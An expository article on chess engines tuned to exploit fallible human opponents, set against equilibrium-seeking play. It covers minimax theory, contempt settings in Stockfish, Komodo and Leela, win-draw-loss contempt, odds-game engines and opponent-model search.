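# Engines tuned to exploit human opponents versus equilibrium-seeking play

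## Equilibrium play, best responses and the cost of assuming a perfect opponent

Most strong programs for chess, Go and similar games look for moves that hold up against the best possible reply. Game theorists call this equilibrium play. A smaller group of programs tries to win as often as possible against opponents who make mistakes, usually people. This exploitative play scores better against a particular imperfect opponent, but a stronger opponent may be able to punish it.

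Computer chess developed around equilibrium play. Claude Shannon's 1950 proposal for a chess program treated the two players as alike, and Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, remarked that researchers had kept this assumption ever since. The assumption provides a guarantee but has a drawback against weaker opponents, and both are easy to state exactly.

### What the minimax theorem guarantees

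In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Chess is zero-sum if a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A strategy is a plan for every situation that can arise, and it may include random choices, such as playing rock a third of the time in rock-paper-scissors.

*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) uses the standard notation for a small game, a table of payoffs written as a matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the first player's payoff when she picks option $i$ and her opponent picks option $j$. If the two choose at random with probabilities $x$ and $y$, her average payoff is $x^{\top}Ay$.

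Now suppose the opponent finds out her probabilities (though not her individual choices) and replies as harmfully as he can. She is left with the minimum of $x^{\top}Ay$ over all his strategies, and the best she can do is to pick the $x$ that makes this minimum as large as possible. Her opponent faces the mirror image of the same problem. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two problems have the same answer:

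$$\max_x \min_y x^{\top}Ay = \min_y \max_x x^{\top}Ay = v$$

The number $v$ is the minimax value of the game. A player may have to randomise to guarantee it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who doesn't randomise can guarantee only −1, because an opponent who knows the throw can beat it. Randomising raises the guaranteed payoff to 0, the most any strategy can achieve.

An equilibrium strategy secures $v$, the value of the game. *Student of Games* (2021) describes such a strategy as perfect defence, meaning that on average it does no worse than $v$ against any opponent, including one who has studied it closely. If a game has several equilibria, either player can take a strategy from any of them and the guarantee still holds, so a program doesn't need to guess which one its opponent is using. With three or more players, or with partly shared interests, the guarantee means much less.

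A best response is a strategy that scores highest against one fixed opponent strategy. A strategy's exploitability is the gap between the game's value and the strategy's payoff against a best response to it, and is zero for equilibrium play.

### Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent

Suppose an opponent throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always throwing paper beats rock and loses to scissors, for an average score of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. Always throwing rock averages 0, and always throwing scissors averages −0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, and this opponent's exploitability is 0.25.

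Uniform play, a third of each throw, earns 0 on average against any opponent, even one who throws rock every round. Always throwing paper collects the 0.25, but if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, it loses 1 a round. If the opponent plays pure scissors in a fraction $f$ of rounds, paper earns $0.25(1-f) - f$ on average, so it comes out ahead as long as $f$ is below 0.2, or one round in five. Poker researchers in particular have worked on compromises between uniform play and full exploitation.

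*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on the chess server Lichess, uses the same game to explain the odd-looking style of versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero that give their opponents a piece. Its moral is that "to exploit someone, you have to become exploitable yourself". This is true of rock-paper-scissors, where uniform play is the only strategy with exploitability zero, but not of every game, and chess is an important exception.

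### Equal moves that are not equally hard to answer

Chess has no hidden information and no simultaneous choices, so neither side needs to randomise. Every position has one of three values under best play: White wins, Black wins, or the game is a draw. This theorem goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1913. With unlimited computing power, a program could find the value by working backwards from the ends of all possible games. This method, called minimax search, chooses the move with the highest value at each of the program's turns and assumes the reply with the lowest value at each opponent node (a position in which the opponent is to move).

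Minimax compares moves only by their values. Donkers (2003) illustrates the consequence in *Nosce Hostem* with a toy game. Five matches lie on a table, two players take turns removing one, two or three, and whoever takes the last match wins. The first player wins by taking one, which leaves four. All three of the second player's moves then lose, so minimax rates them as equal.

But they differ in how easily his opponent can go wrong. If he takes three, she wins by taking the one match left. If he takes two, she has two legal moves, and one of them wins. If he takes one, she has three legal moves, and only taking all three remaining matches wins. Against someone who picks legal moves at random, these "equal" moves therefore win 0, 1/2 and 2/3 of the time. Donkers adds that if the first player never takes three matches and the second player knows it, taking one wins by force.

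The second player in this example doesn't have to become exploitable. He was already losing against perfect play, so he picks the losing move that a fallible opponent is most likely to answer wrongly. The Lichess post's conclusion fails whenever several moves have the same minimax value, which is very common in chess.

Researchers can measure how much the difference between such moves matters against people, because computers have solved all chess endgames with few pieces. Salant and Spenkuch (2021), in *Complexity and Choice*, matched these solutions to about 227 million endgame decisions by nearly a quarter of a million experienced Lichess players. They counted a mistake whenever a player had a winning move and chose one that drew or lost. Minimax gives all positions with a winning move the same value, but players made mistakes about 3% of the time when they could force checkmate within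 fifteen moves and more than 20% of the time when the quickest mate took more than sixty.

Those are raw frequencies, and positions with long mates surely differ from those with short mates in other ways too. But Salant and Spenkuch found the same pattern when they compared winning moves in the same position, with players choosing the quicker wins more often. Replacing one losing alternative with a drawing one also raised the frequency of mistakes by about 0.84 percentage points, or 14% of the average rate, presumably because a draw is harder to tell from a win than a loss is.

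Programs that play from solved endgames usually break ties when they are losing by delaying mate as long as possible. Given these error rates, that is a reasonable but crude way to make the game hard for people. Jansen showed that a program can do better in the endgame of king and queen against king and rook, which the queen's side should nearly always win. He built a defending program from an analysis of how people play this endgame, and his human subjects made larger errors on average against it than against a standard program working from the solved endgame. This is direct evidence, though from a single narrow endgame, that the optimal defence is not always the one that gives people the most trouble. Haworth later proposed a more general tool, a model of fallible players at graded levels of competence that can distinguish between moves of equal theoretical value.

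### Starting a piece down

In an ordinary game, an engine takes a risk if it tries to exploit its opponent by playing a weaker move rather than choosing among equally good ones. Chess is probably a draw with best play, so setting a trap with an inferior move may turn a draw into a loss.

An odds game changes this. The stronger side starts with a handicap, for example without a knight, rook or queen. Nobody has solved chess from such a position, but the side missing a queen is almost certainly lost against perfect play. A loss is already the worst possible result, so no move can reduce what the engine has guaranteed, and every strategy it could adopt has exploitability zero. Minimax gives no guidance at all until the opponent errs. Every half-point the engine scores must come from an opponent's mistake, and the likelihood of mistakes is exactly what minimax leaves out. (Once the opponent has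 erred, accuracy matters again: the engine has to keep the draw or the win that it was given.)

An exchange on a computer-chess forum illustrates the disagreement. One member asked whether the other disputed that the side a knight down is "likely objectively lost". Laskos (2019), in *Knight equals 48 pawns?*, replied, "Against me?" The first member held that an engine's evaluation should measure a position under best play, whatever a weaker opponent might do. Both views of evaluation are coherent, but only Laskos's, which takes the opponent into account, helps an engine choose a move in an odds game.

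### How engines search, and what more search does

No engine can work backwards from the end of a chess game, so real programs explore part of the tree of possible continuations and estimate the value of the positions where they stop. These estimates are finer than win, draw and loss, so in practice an engine does prefer some lost positions to others. But as Donkers notes, minimax search built on such estimates assumes an opponent who uses the same evaluation and the same search. The engine's preferences among lost positions therefore reflect how well each would hold up against a copy of itself.

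For decades the strongest chess programs used alpha-beta search, a form of minimax that skips branches that provably cannot affect the result. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero, which works differently. The odds engines descend from AlphaZero through Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program. AlphaZero's neural network outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move a probability, as a first guess at which moves deserve attention. The value estimates the game's result.

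A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search combines the two. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree, at every position $s$ taking the move $a$ with the highest sum $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$. $Q$ is the average value of the positions found so far beyond that move, from the point of view of the side to move. $U$ is a bonus for moves that the policy favours and the search has neglected:

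$$U(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $P$ is the policy's probability, $N$ counts visits and $c$ is a constant. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the engine uses the result to update the averages along the path. After the chosen number of simulations, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

This search averages position evaluations, whereas minimax takes their maximum or minimum, depending on whose move it is. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network because its evaluation errors tend to cancel out over many positions, while alpha-beta carries the largest errors up to the root. Early in the search, the visits at an opponent node follow the policy's first guesses, which include some poor replies. With more simulations, visits concentrate on the strongest reply and the average moves toward the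 minimax value, so a longer search models a stronger opponent.

Assuming a perfect opponent can hurt an engine that gives odds. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured ordinary Monte Carlo tree search at queen odds against one fixed opponent. It won 23.43% of games when it searched 100 positions per move, 35.25% with 800, and 25.40% with 20,000. A commenter in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, while warning that the facts were uncertain, explained such a decline by saying that past about 1,000 simulations the network "would refute its best ideas". It finds the reply that defeats a trap and abandons the trap, even though a human opponent might never have found that reply.

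Results against a single opponent are weak evidence for the exact percentages. But Joshi also reports that the operators of Leela's odds versions had to cap the search at around 800 positions per move for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. Extra search stops helping sooner when the handicap is larger. This is the order we would expect if search hurts because it assumes good replies, since an engine that is further behind needs its opponent to make more mistakes. More recent odds engines avoid the problem with changes to the search and with specially trained networks. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that these networks learn from games against an imitation of strong human play.

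### Self-play and why it leads toward equilibrium

AlphaZero's network learned its policy and value through self-play. It started from random parameters, was given only the rules of chess, and ran 800 simulations for each move. Training moved the network's value closer to the actual game results and its policy closer to the search's visit counts. The search improves on the network's guesses, and the network learns to make those improved guesses directly, so the next round of search starts from better guesses. After nine hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, and 44 million games, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against Stockfish, then a leading alpha-beta engine.

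In self-play, training rewards a program for any trick that beats its current version. Later versions face that trick in their own games and learn to counter it. This process can settle only when neither side can improve its result by changing strategy, which in a two-player zero-sum game is an equilibrium.

The best-known formal model of players adapting to each other is fictitious play, from 1951, in which each player repeatedly computes a best response to the opponent's average behaviour so far. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) cites the proof that in two-player zero-sum games these averages converge to an equilibrium. The strategy played at any given moment may not converge. *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) points out that a best response is usually a single definite choice, so it can keep changing while the average settles. A rock-paper-scissors learner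 that trains only against its latest version will cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever.

AlphaZero trains against its latest version, so the theorem about averages does not cover it. This is less of a problem in chess than in rock-paper-scissors because chess has an equilibrium that needs no randomness. The case that self-play approaches equilibrium in chess therefore rests partly on theory and partly on the observed strength of the programs. Their style of play is also consistent with it. When Joshi had an engine play itself with ordinary search at 1,000 positions per move, most games were draws, and both sides were quick to exchange pieces and head for a drawn endgame. This is sound against an equal, but it is close to the worst plan for a side that starts a queen down, because that side needs its pieces to create problems for the opponent.

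The value output also assumes that the opponent is a copy of the program. From a queen down, its estimate should be close to a certain loss whatever the move, so the differences between moves are small and probably noisy. The rules of the AlphaZero match required Stockfish to resign once its evaluation had stood at −900 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) for ten consecutive moves. A queen is usually counted as nine pawns, so a queen-odds game begins at about that evaluation.

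### What an Elo rating measures

The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, which turns a difference in ratings into an expected score. With a draw worth half a point, player A's expected score against player B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a 200-point lead gives about 0.76, and a 400-point lead gives about 0.91. Players gain rating when they score above expectation and lose rating when they score below it.

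A draw against an opponent rated 400 points lower reduces a player's rating, even if a draw was the correct minimax result. This is one motive for contempt, a setting that makes an engine avoid draws on the assumption that its opponent is weaker. The expected score also doesn't show risk, since 0.75 could mean three wins and a loss in four games, or two wins and two draws.

An Elo rating summarises a player's average results against the opponents it has met, while exploitability measures how badly it would do against the opponent best able to beat it. Nobody can compute exploitability for chess, because that would require finding a best response over the whole game. An engine can have a very high rating and still have a weakness that no opponent in its pool has found. A rating earned against other engines from level positions is also weak evidence of how often the engine would beat a person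 after giving up its queen.

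## Contempt settings

The simplest way to tune an engine for weaker opponents is to change the value it assigns to a draw. More elaborate contempt settings change its evaluation of every position. The most detailed one, in Leela Chess Zero, recalculates the chances of a win, draw and loss for two players of given ratings.

### Scoring a draw below zero

An engine normally scores a draw as 0. Suppose it evaluates its position at −10 centipawns and can force a draw by repeating moves. Since 0 is better than −10, it repeats. This is sensible against an equally strong opponent, but a much weaker one would probably have made a mistake if the game had continued.

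In October 2012, Stockfish began scoring draws by repetition or the fifty-move rule at minus its contempt setting, in centipawns. Marco Costalba (2012), in *Dev Builds » 20121005-0628*, described his change as "very crude and very basic". With contempt at 20, a draw counts as −20, so Stockfish plays on from any position it evaluates above −20. A negative setting makes a draw worth more than 0, so the engine takes one even from a slightly better position, which makes sense against a stronger opponent. Costalba left the default at zero.

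An engine with draw-score contempt still runs minimax and assumes the best reply, but it values a draw at slightly less than halfway between a win and a loss. If the engine could solve chess, the setting would change nothing, because minimax needs only the ranking of outcomes and a draw would still rank between a win and a loss. The setting has an effect because real evaluations are estimates that fall between the values of those three outcomes. Using it is a bet that a position estimated at −10 will turn out better than a draw against this particular opponent.

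Declining draws helps the engine if it goes on to win more of those games than it loses. Against an equal opponent it should lose more of them, because it declines draws when its position is worse. Higher settings make it play on from even worse positions. With contempt at 100, it would refuse a repetition when almost a pawn behind.

High contempt can even produce extra draws, as one poster pointed out in *Contempt and the ELO model*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess. Suppose the engine is choosing between two moves. Move A allows a forced draw, but this opponent is likely to miss it and play a losing move. Move B allows no forced draw but leaves the engine half a pawn worse. With very high contempt, the engine chooses B and then has to struggle for a draw in a game it would probably have won with A.

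Eight days after his first version, Costalba (2012) reduced the contempt setting's effect as the game went on, because it seemed harmful in endgames (*Scale contempt factor to zero at endgame*). Leela's developers tried their own draw score in March 2020. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, it had little effect on the program's choice of openings.

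### Keeping the pieces on

Changing the draw score affects the engine's choice of move only when its search reaches a draw. It does little to discourage a queen trade that leads to a drawish endgame if the draw is forty moves away.

Stockfish's developers addressed contempt in December 2017. Stéphane Nicolet (2017) explained in *Dev Builds » 20171205-0625* that the strongest programs at the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a long-running computer tournament, had profited from staying in a complicated middlegame when slightly worse, where Stockfish would have simplified into a drawn endgame.

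At the time Stockfish computed two evaluations of each position, a middlegame score $m$ and an endgame score $e$, and mixed them according to how much material was left. Write $\varphi$ for the weight on the middlegame score, which falls from 1 to 0 as pieces leave the board. Code that a poster quoted in Vinvin (2018), in *To analysis.sesse.net owner*, added the contempt value $c$ to the middlegame score in full and to the endgame score at half weight:

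$$\varphi(m+c) + (1-\varphi)\left(e+\tfrac{c}{2}\right) = \varphi m + (1-\varphi)e + \frac{c(1+\varphi)}{2}$$

Contempt affects the evaluation only through the last term. If $c$ is 24, Stockfish gets a bonus of 24 centipawns with a full board and 12 in a pure endgame, while a repetition still scores 0. Exchanging down to an endgame therefore reduces the bonus by 12 centipawns, and a draw loses all of it, up to 24. If the bonus were the same in every position, it would affect only comparisons with a draw, and the setting would be equivalent to Costalba's.

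Nicolet tested the change against Stockfish 7 in matches of 20,000 games. The existing program scored 121 Elo above Stockfish 7, and the new version, with contempt set to 40, scored 154 Elo above it.

In January 2018, Nicolet looked for the highest contempt setting that did not weaken Stockfish against the current version of itself (Nicolet 2018, *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326*). The tests were designed to distinguish a loss of 3 Elo from a gain of 1. Settings of 10, 15 and 20 passed and 25 failed, so he made 20 the default.

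By November 2018 the default had risen to 21, and Vizvezdenec (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20181119-0847*, raised it to 24, where it stayed. Before the change, the developers played 40,000 games at each setting against Stockfish 9. The Elo results were almost identical, at 51.7 and 52.2, but with contempt at 24 Stockfish won 272 more games, lost 212 more and drew 484 fewer. The higher setting had turned draws into wins and losses in nearly equal numbers, which is about what one would expect against an only modestly weaker opponent.

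Stefano Cardanobile (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180209-1807*, replaced the fixed contempt bonus with one that depended on the evaluation of the current position. His version started from 18 centipawns and added up to 20 when Stockfish was ahead by two pawns or more, or subtracted up to 20 when it was behind by as much, so contempt could range from −2 to 38. With this change, the engine keeps the tension when it is winning and more readily simplifies or accepts a draw when it is losing. The adjustment also helped against equal opponents, and the developers kept it after they dropped the rest of the contempt setting.

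Contempt was less popular with people who used Stockfish to analyse games. Vinvin, a forum poster, noticed that a website's evaluations favoured whichever side was to move, which made its graphs zigzag, and guessed that contempt was the cause. Another poster in the thread compiled his own versions of Stockfish without it. These users wanted an evaluation of the position, but Stockfish's evaluation assumed that the side to move had a weaker opponent.

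Komodo, a commercial engine, had a contempt setting modeled more explicitly on human play. One of its developers, who posts as mjlef, wrote in a passage quoted by hgm in *Wilo rating properties from FGRL rating lists* that he and his colleagues had tried to make the setting imitate a grandmaster facing a weaker player. Such a grandmaster tends to avoid exchanges and keep the board open and complex, so that the opponent has more chances to blunder or to play a move that shows a poorer understanding of the game. The developer agreed that zero was the best setting against closely matched programs, or against a field with both stronger and weaker opponents.

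Larry Kaufman, also of the Komodo team, gave an example in the same thread of why exchanges matter. A player about half a pawn ahead can keep the queens on, with a 60% chance of winning, 20% of drawing and 20% of losing, or trade them and reach an endgame with a 24% chance of winning, 75% of drawing and 1% of losing. Keeping the queens scores 0.70 on average and trading them scores 0.615. A player with accurate probabilities for the actual opponent would make the right choice without a contempt setting. Stockfish's bonus for material on the board is a stand-in for those probabilities.

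### Why Stockfish dropped the setting

In 2020 Stockfish adopted NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates positions quickly enough for alpha-beta search. In June 2021 Nicolet removed the contempt option (*Dev Builds » 20210621-2058*), keeping only the part that followed the evaluation, which he renamed "trend". He wrote that the developers had tried hard to make contempt work with the network, "but nothing really worked". He advised anyone who still wanted the option to download the July 2020 version, the last with a search tuned for the older evaluation.

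In *Stockfish no longer has contempt*, a discussion of the contempt option's removal, Birchfield (2021) argued that the option had only ever made evaluations less accurate. A poster named syzygy replied that it had worked but was incompatible with NNUE. Contempt adjusted the old evaluation's separate middlegame and endgame scores, whereas the network outputs a single number.

A few hours later he withdrew the claim, because the contempt term can be separated from the rest of the evaluation, as the equation above shows. A programmer can compute $c(1+\varphi)/2$ from the material on the board and add it to any evaluation, including a network's. Syzygy then found that someone had apparently tested something similar, with no clear effect. Other posters reported that contempt worked in Komodo Dragon, which also uses NNUE. The difficulty was therefore specific to Stockfish, and neither the discussion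 nor Nicolet's note establishes its cause. The network may already have valued remaining material about as highly as was useful, but this is a guess.

Syzygy also suggested giving the network an extra input indicating which side Stockfish was playing. The training games would then have to match Stockfish against a weaker engine, and an adjustable setting would need games against opponents of many strengths, which he thought "terribly messy". The odds networks for Leela later used a similar approach, with a weaker side that imitated human play.

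### Win, draw and loss at given ratings

Since February 2019, the network in Leela (Lc0) has estimated separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss (WDL). These probabilities describe games between very strong, evenly matched players. Version 0.30.0, released in 2023, converts them into estimates for two players of specified ratings. The search then uses the converted values, so the engine favors positions in which the stronger player's advantage counts for more.

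The conversion relies on a simple model of where draws come from. Imagine that each game from a position produces a random number, centred on $\mu$ and with spread $s$. If the number is above 1 the engine wins, if it is below −1 the engine loses, and anything in between is a draw. $\mu$ measures who stands better, and $s$ measures how unpredictable the position is. With a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal one, the probabilities are

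$$W = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1-\mu)/s}}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1+\mu)/s}}$$

Rearranging these recovers $\mu$ and $s$ from the network's $W$ and $L$. If $a = \ln(1/L-1)$ and $b = \ln(1/W-1)$, then

$$s = \frac{2}{a+b}, \qquad \mu = \frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

When $\mu = 1$, the chance of winning is 50%, whatever the spread. Leela's new evaluation scale follows the same convention, where +1.00 means White wins half the time.

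The role of $s$ became public after a chess blogger invented a formula for a position's sharpness, meaning how easily either side can go wrong. A Leela developer sent him the sharpness formula that WDL contempt used, and ChessEngineLab adopted it in *Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL*. Ajedrecista wrote it as $s^2$, in the notation above, in *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*. Another poster traced the model behind it to BayesElo, a program for calculating ratings, and noted that $WL/D$, where $D$ is the probability of a draw, ranks positions in the same order and is much easier to compute.

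Leela's developers referred readers to the program's code for the details. The two accounts of the formula suggest that a rating gap moves $\mu$ by an amount proportional to $s^2$:

$$\mu' = \mu + k s^2$$

where $k$ grows with the gap. Putting $\mu'$ back into the formulas for $W$ and $L$ gives the adjusted probabilities. Consider two level positions and $k = 0.3$. In the quiet one, each side wins 5% of games. Then $s$ is 0.34, $\mu$ moves from 0 to 0.035, and the probabilities become 5.5% and 4.5%. In the sharp one, each side wins 30%. Here $s$ is 1.18, $\mu$ moves to 0.42, and the probabilities become 38% and 23%. The engine's margin of wins over losses rises by about 0.01 in the quiet position and 0.15 in the sharp one, so it steers for the sharp one.

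Almost all of this preference comes from the factor $s^2$. If the rating gap moved $\mu$ by 0.1 in every position, the quiet position would gain about 0.028 and the sharp one about 0.036, so the engine would have only a slight preference between them.

ChessEngineLab's examples show how much $s^2$ varies. Stockfish evaluated two positions at about −0.5, but their sharpness scores were 1.8 and 0.14. In the sharper one, from a game between grandmasters Fabiano Caruana and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, White was a piece and three pawns down, but Black had serious trouble developing his pieces. The same rating gap would move $\mu$ about thirteen times as far there as in the other position. In a level position from the blogger's own game, removing the queens and rooks cut the score from 0.31 to 0.16. Using $s^2$ therefore gives a program an incentive to keep pieces on against a weaker player, as Komodo's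 developers wanted, without an explicit rule about exchanges.

### Leela's settings in use

The user describes the two players with a handful of options.

| Option | What it sets |
|---|---|
| `WDLCalibrationElo` | The rating of the player whose side Leela takes. It determines how accurate the play is and so how many games are drawn. |
| `Contempt` | That player's rating minus the opponent's. A negative value means a stronger opponent. |
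| `ContemptMode` | Which side the gap applies to: White, Black, or whichever side Leela is playing. |
| `WDLContemptAttenuation` | A multiplier on the effect of contempt. At 0.5, a gap of 400 acts like 200. |
| `WDLEvalObjectivity` | Whether Leela displays its evaluation for these two players (0) or an objective one (1). |
| `WDLDrawRateReference` | The network's own estimate of the draw rate from the starting position, which the conversion needs as a baseline. |

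The same rating gap, such as 200 points, has less effect on the result of any one position when the calibration rating is higher, because stronger players make fewer mistakes.

For games at knight odds, Leela's developers suggested a calibration rating of 2700 with contempt at 250. In their tests, Leela still played reasonably when it started without both a rook and a knight, but it did poorly without a bishop. Leela used this method for odds games before it had networks trained for them.

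The grandmaster Matthew Sadler used the feature to look for surprise openings, with settings for a 2700-rated player facing an opponent rated 400 points lower. It produced an early advance of White's g-pawn in the Semi-Slav Defence, a line that masters hardly ever play. He found Stockfish and Komodo unhelpful for testing the resulting positions, because they immediately headed for a worse but tenable endgame. Testing such an idea requires an opponent with the same settings that produced it. For games against much stronger opponents, Sadler recommended negative contempt for finding very solid lines.

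Human chess ratings fit the first version badly. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* explains that users of version 0.30 should have entered 2750 and 2550 to simulate a 2700 player against a 2300 player, because entering the real ratings produced far too large a gap. It estimates that Sadler's settings were closer to 2300 against 1950, even though he had halved the effect. When one of his readers tried a calibration rating of 1800 or 2200, Leela moved its king to c3 and back to c2 between moves 5 and 8. Version 0.31 corrected the rating scale and, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Releases*, also let users change the limit on how large $s$ can be.

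### When the assumed gap is too large

The most public failure came in January 2023, when Leela lost a TCEC game to Cheese, a far weaker engine. Plutie (2023) explained in *Cheese* that Leela was running an early form of WDL contempt, set for a gap of 660 Elo, of which the program applied 60%. With this setting, Leela estimated its chance of winning at 80% from the opening position, and the estimate was still 80% after several unsound piece sacrifices. The developers then capped the gap at 420 Elo.

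The model above can reproduce this kind of error when we add another position to the quiet and sharp ones used earlier. An engine could reach the new position by an unsound sacrifice, and it wins from there 16% of the time and loses 50%. The last three columns give wins minus losses.

| Position | Win, draw, loss | No contempt | $k = 0.3$ | $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, level | 5%, 90%, 5% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
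| Sharp, level | 30%, 40%, 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Sharp, after the sacrifice | 16%, 34%, 50% | −0.34 | −0.20 | 0.16 |

With moderate contempt, the engine scores the quiet position above the sacrifice. At $k = 1$ it scores the sacrifice higher, because the resulting position is so unpredictable that the assumed rating gap more than makes up for the lost material.

H. G. Muller, a chess programmer who posts as hgm, objected in the discussion of the Cheese game that contempt should never have this effect. He argued that an engine should prefer a larger advantage to a smaller one against any given opponent. In his view, contempt should make the engine avoid simplifying positions that aren't yet won, but never encourage it to throw away material. Leela's method follows this preference for the larger advantage when two positions are equally sharp, since a higher $\mu$ then always gives a better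 result, but violates it when the smaller advantage comes with more sharpness.

Muller's rule is too strict in general, because a real player 600 points weaker might well lose from the better side of a wild position. But it is a good safeguard when the size of the effect is uncertain, and here the estimate of that size was badly wrong. A later set of TCEC settings for Leela Chess Zero listed contempt at 0 and the calibration rating at 3600.

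### One rating is not enough

The Elo formula predicts a result from the difference between two ratings. If a setting improves an engine's results against weak opponents and worsens them against strong ones, no single rating can describe the change. A poster named Michel raised this objection in *Contempt and the ELO model*, and Stockfish's tests support it. Setting contempt to 40 increased the program's lead over Stockfish 7 by 33 Elo, but even 25 was too high against an equally strong opponent. Stockfish's rating would rise if it were calculated from the first result and fall slightly if it were calculated from the second.

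Michel proposed giving each engine a second number, its aggressiveness $g$, and replacing the rating difference with

$$g_1\,g_2\,(R_1 - R_2)$$

If contempt raises Stockfish's $g$ from 1 to 1.27, a lead of 121 Elo becomes 154, as in the test, but a deficit of 121 also becomes 154. The formula leaves results between equals unchanged, so it doesn't account for the worse results that Nicolet found there. Muller suggested instead that contempt should reduce the number of draws in the model, with the rating difference determining how many of the removed draws become wins and how many become losses.

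Kirill Kryukov, who ran a rating list, calculated how each engine's results varied with the strength of its opponents. Some engines' results varied markedly, but he reported that severe bugs caused this more often than contempt did. An engine may therefore do unusually well against weak opponents without exploiting them.

In *Stockfish ab sofort mit default Contempt +20*, Stefan Pohl (2018) found that contempt gained Stockfish only about 5 Elo against two top engines and three somewhat weaker ones. He expected a considerably larger gain on the public rating lists, where Stockfish played many much weaker programs. Muller called this exploiting a flaw in the lists, since the setting raised an engine's rating while making it weaker against its real rivals. He had a point, since one of Vizvezdenec's stated reasons for raising the default to 24 was "to top the rating lists".

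### What contempt knows about the opponent

In most engines, contempt is a single number that the user sets before the game. The protocol that connects chess programs to their interfaces can pass along the opponent's rating, but mjlef noted that very few interfaces did so. Muller thought it would be different if an engine worked out its own contempt during the game from the quality of the opponent's moves.

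Leela's contempt setting uses only the rating gap and a general error rate inferred from the calibration rating. It has no information about which mistakes the opponent tends to make, so it treats two players rated 2300 the same even if one is a strong tactician who mishandles endgames and the other is the reverse. Sadler cautioned that a weaker opponent doesn't always call for wilder play, because the right approach depends on the strengths of both players.

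Nor does WDL contempt change how the search chooses the opponent's moves. The network's policy stays the same, which is why the developers recommend searching at least 10,000 positions, so that the adjusted values can outweigh its first guesses. They also warn that the calibration rating doesn't weaken the search, which continues to find tactics far beyond the simulated player. (Joshi's search-contempt, despite its name, does alter the search.)

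With contempt switched on, Leela still abandons a trap once its search finds the refutation, even if nine out of ten 2300-rated players would fall into it. The setting only adjusts the estimated winning chances in the position after the refutation.

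## Search that expects the opponent to err

An engine can find the refutation of its own trap and still play the trap, provided that its search allows for the chance that the opponent will miss it. At the engine's own turns, the search picks the best move as before. At opponent nodes, where minimax would count only the best reply, it averages over the replies that this opponent is likely to make:

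$$v(s)=\begin{cases}\max_a v(s,a) & \text{engine to move}\\[4pt] \sum_a p(a\mid s)\,v(s,a) & \text{opponent to move}\end{cases}$$

Here $v(s,a)$ is the value, from the engine's side, of the position after move $a$ in position $s$, and $p(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the opponent plays that move. If $p$ puts all its weight on the best reply, the formula reduces to minimax. If $p$ is exactly right and the engine can search to the end of the game, the formula gives a best response to this opponent. In practice the engine has to guess $p$ and, wherever the search stops, estimate $v$, and errors in the two harm its play in different ways.

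Reibman and Ballard made an early guess at $p$ in 1983. As Donkers describes it, they ranked the opponent's replies from best to worst and reduced the probability by a constant factor at each step. With a factor of one half and three legal replies, the opponent plays the best one 57% of the time, the second 29% and the worst 14%. Donkers objects that the model gives the same error rate in easy and difficult positions, and that it ranks the replies by values that already include the opponent's later mistakes. The simulated opponent therefore plans around its own future blunders, which no real player could do.

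### When a deliberate mistake pays

Setting a trap often means playing a move that is worse against correct play. Jansen used a small model to work out when this is worth doing. The engine knows the true value of every position and chooses between the correct move and a mistake that loses $\delta_e$. The opponent then errs with probability $p$, losing $\delta_o$, and otherwise replies correctly. The engine's forecast of whether the opponent will err in a given position is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$.

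A deliberate mistake makes sense only if the engine forecasts that the opponent will err after it and would have replied correctly to the better move. Even then, it pays on average only if

$$\frac{\delta_o}{\delta_e} > \frac{(p+\varepsilon-2p\varepsilon)(1-p-\varepsilon+2p\varepsilon)}{p(1-p)(1-2\varepsilon)}$$

With perfect forecasts the right-hand side is 1, so the opponent's mistake only has to be bigger than the engine's. The right-hand side grows without limit as the forecasts get closer to coin tosses ($\varepsilon = 1/2$) and, unless the forecasts are perfect, as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Traps work best against players of middling strength, because an opponent who never errs won't fall for a trap and one who always errs will go wrong without it.

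Jansen's figures for the endgame of king and queen against king and rook show how tight this condition is. In 24 games by masters and grandmasters, the side with the queen made a mistake about every third move, and the average mistake delayed the win by 2.24 moves. Jansen estimated the forecast error at between 15% and 40%. At 25%, the right-hand side is about 2.2, so the defender can justify giving up at most roughly one move to set a trap. The limit is about one and a half moves at 15%, but only 0.4 of a move at 40%, which rules out deliberate mistakes because even the smallest gives up a whole move.

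The first version of Jansen's defending program could give up as many as three moves at a time, and it did no better than choosing at random among the optimal defences. The condition may explain this, because giving up three moves is too much at any of these error rates. *Reference Fallible Endgame Play* reaches a related conclusion for attackers of graded competence. As competence rises, the attacker's expected number of wasted moves falls towards zero, and beyond a certain level the defender can rule out speculative play.

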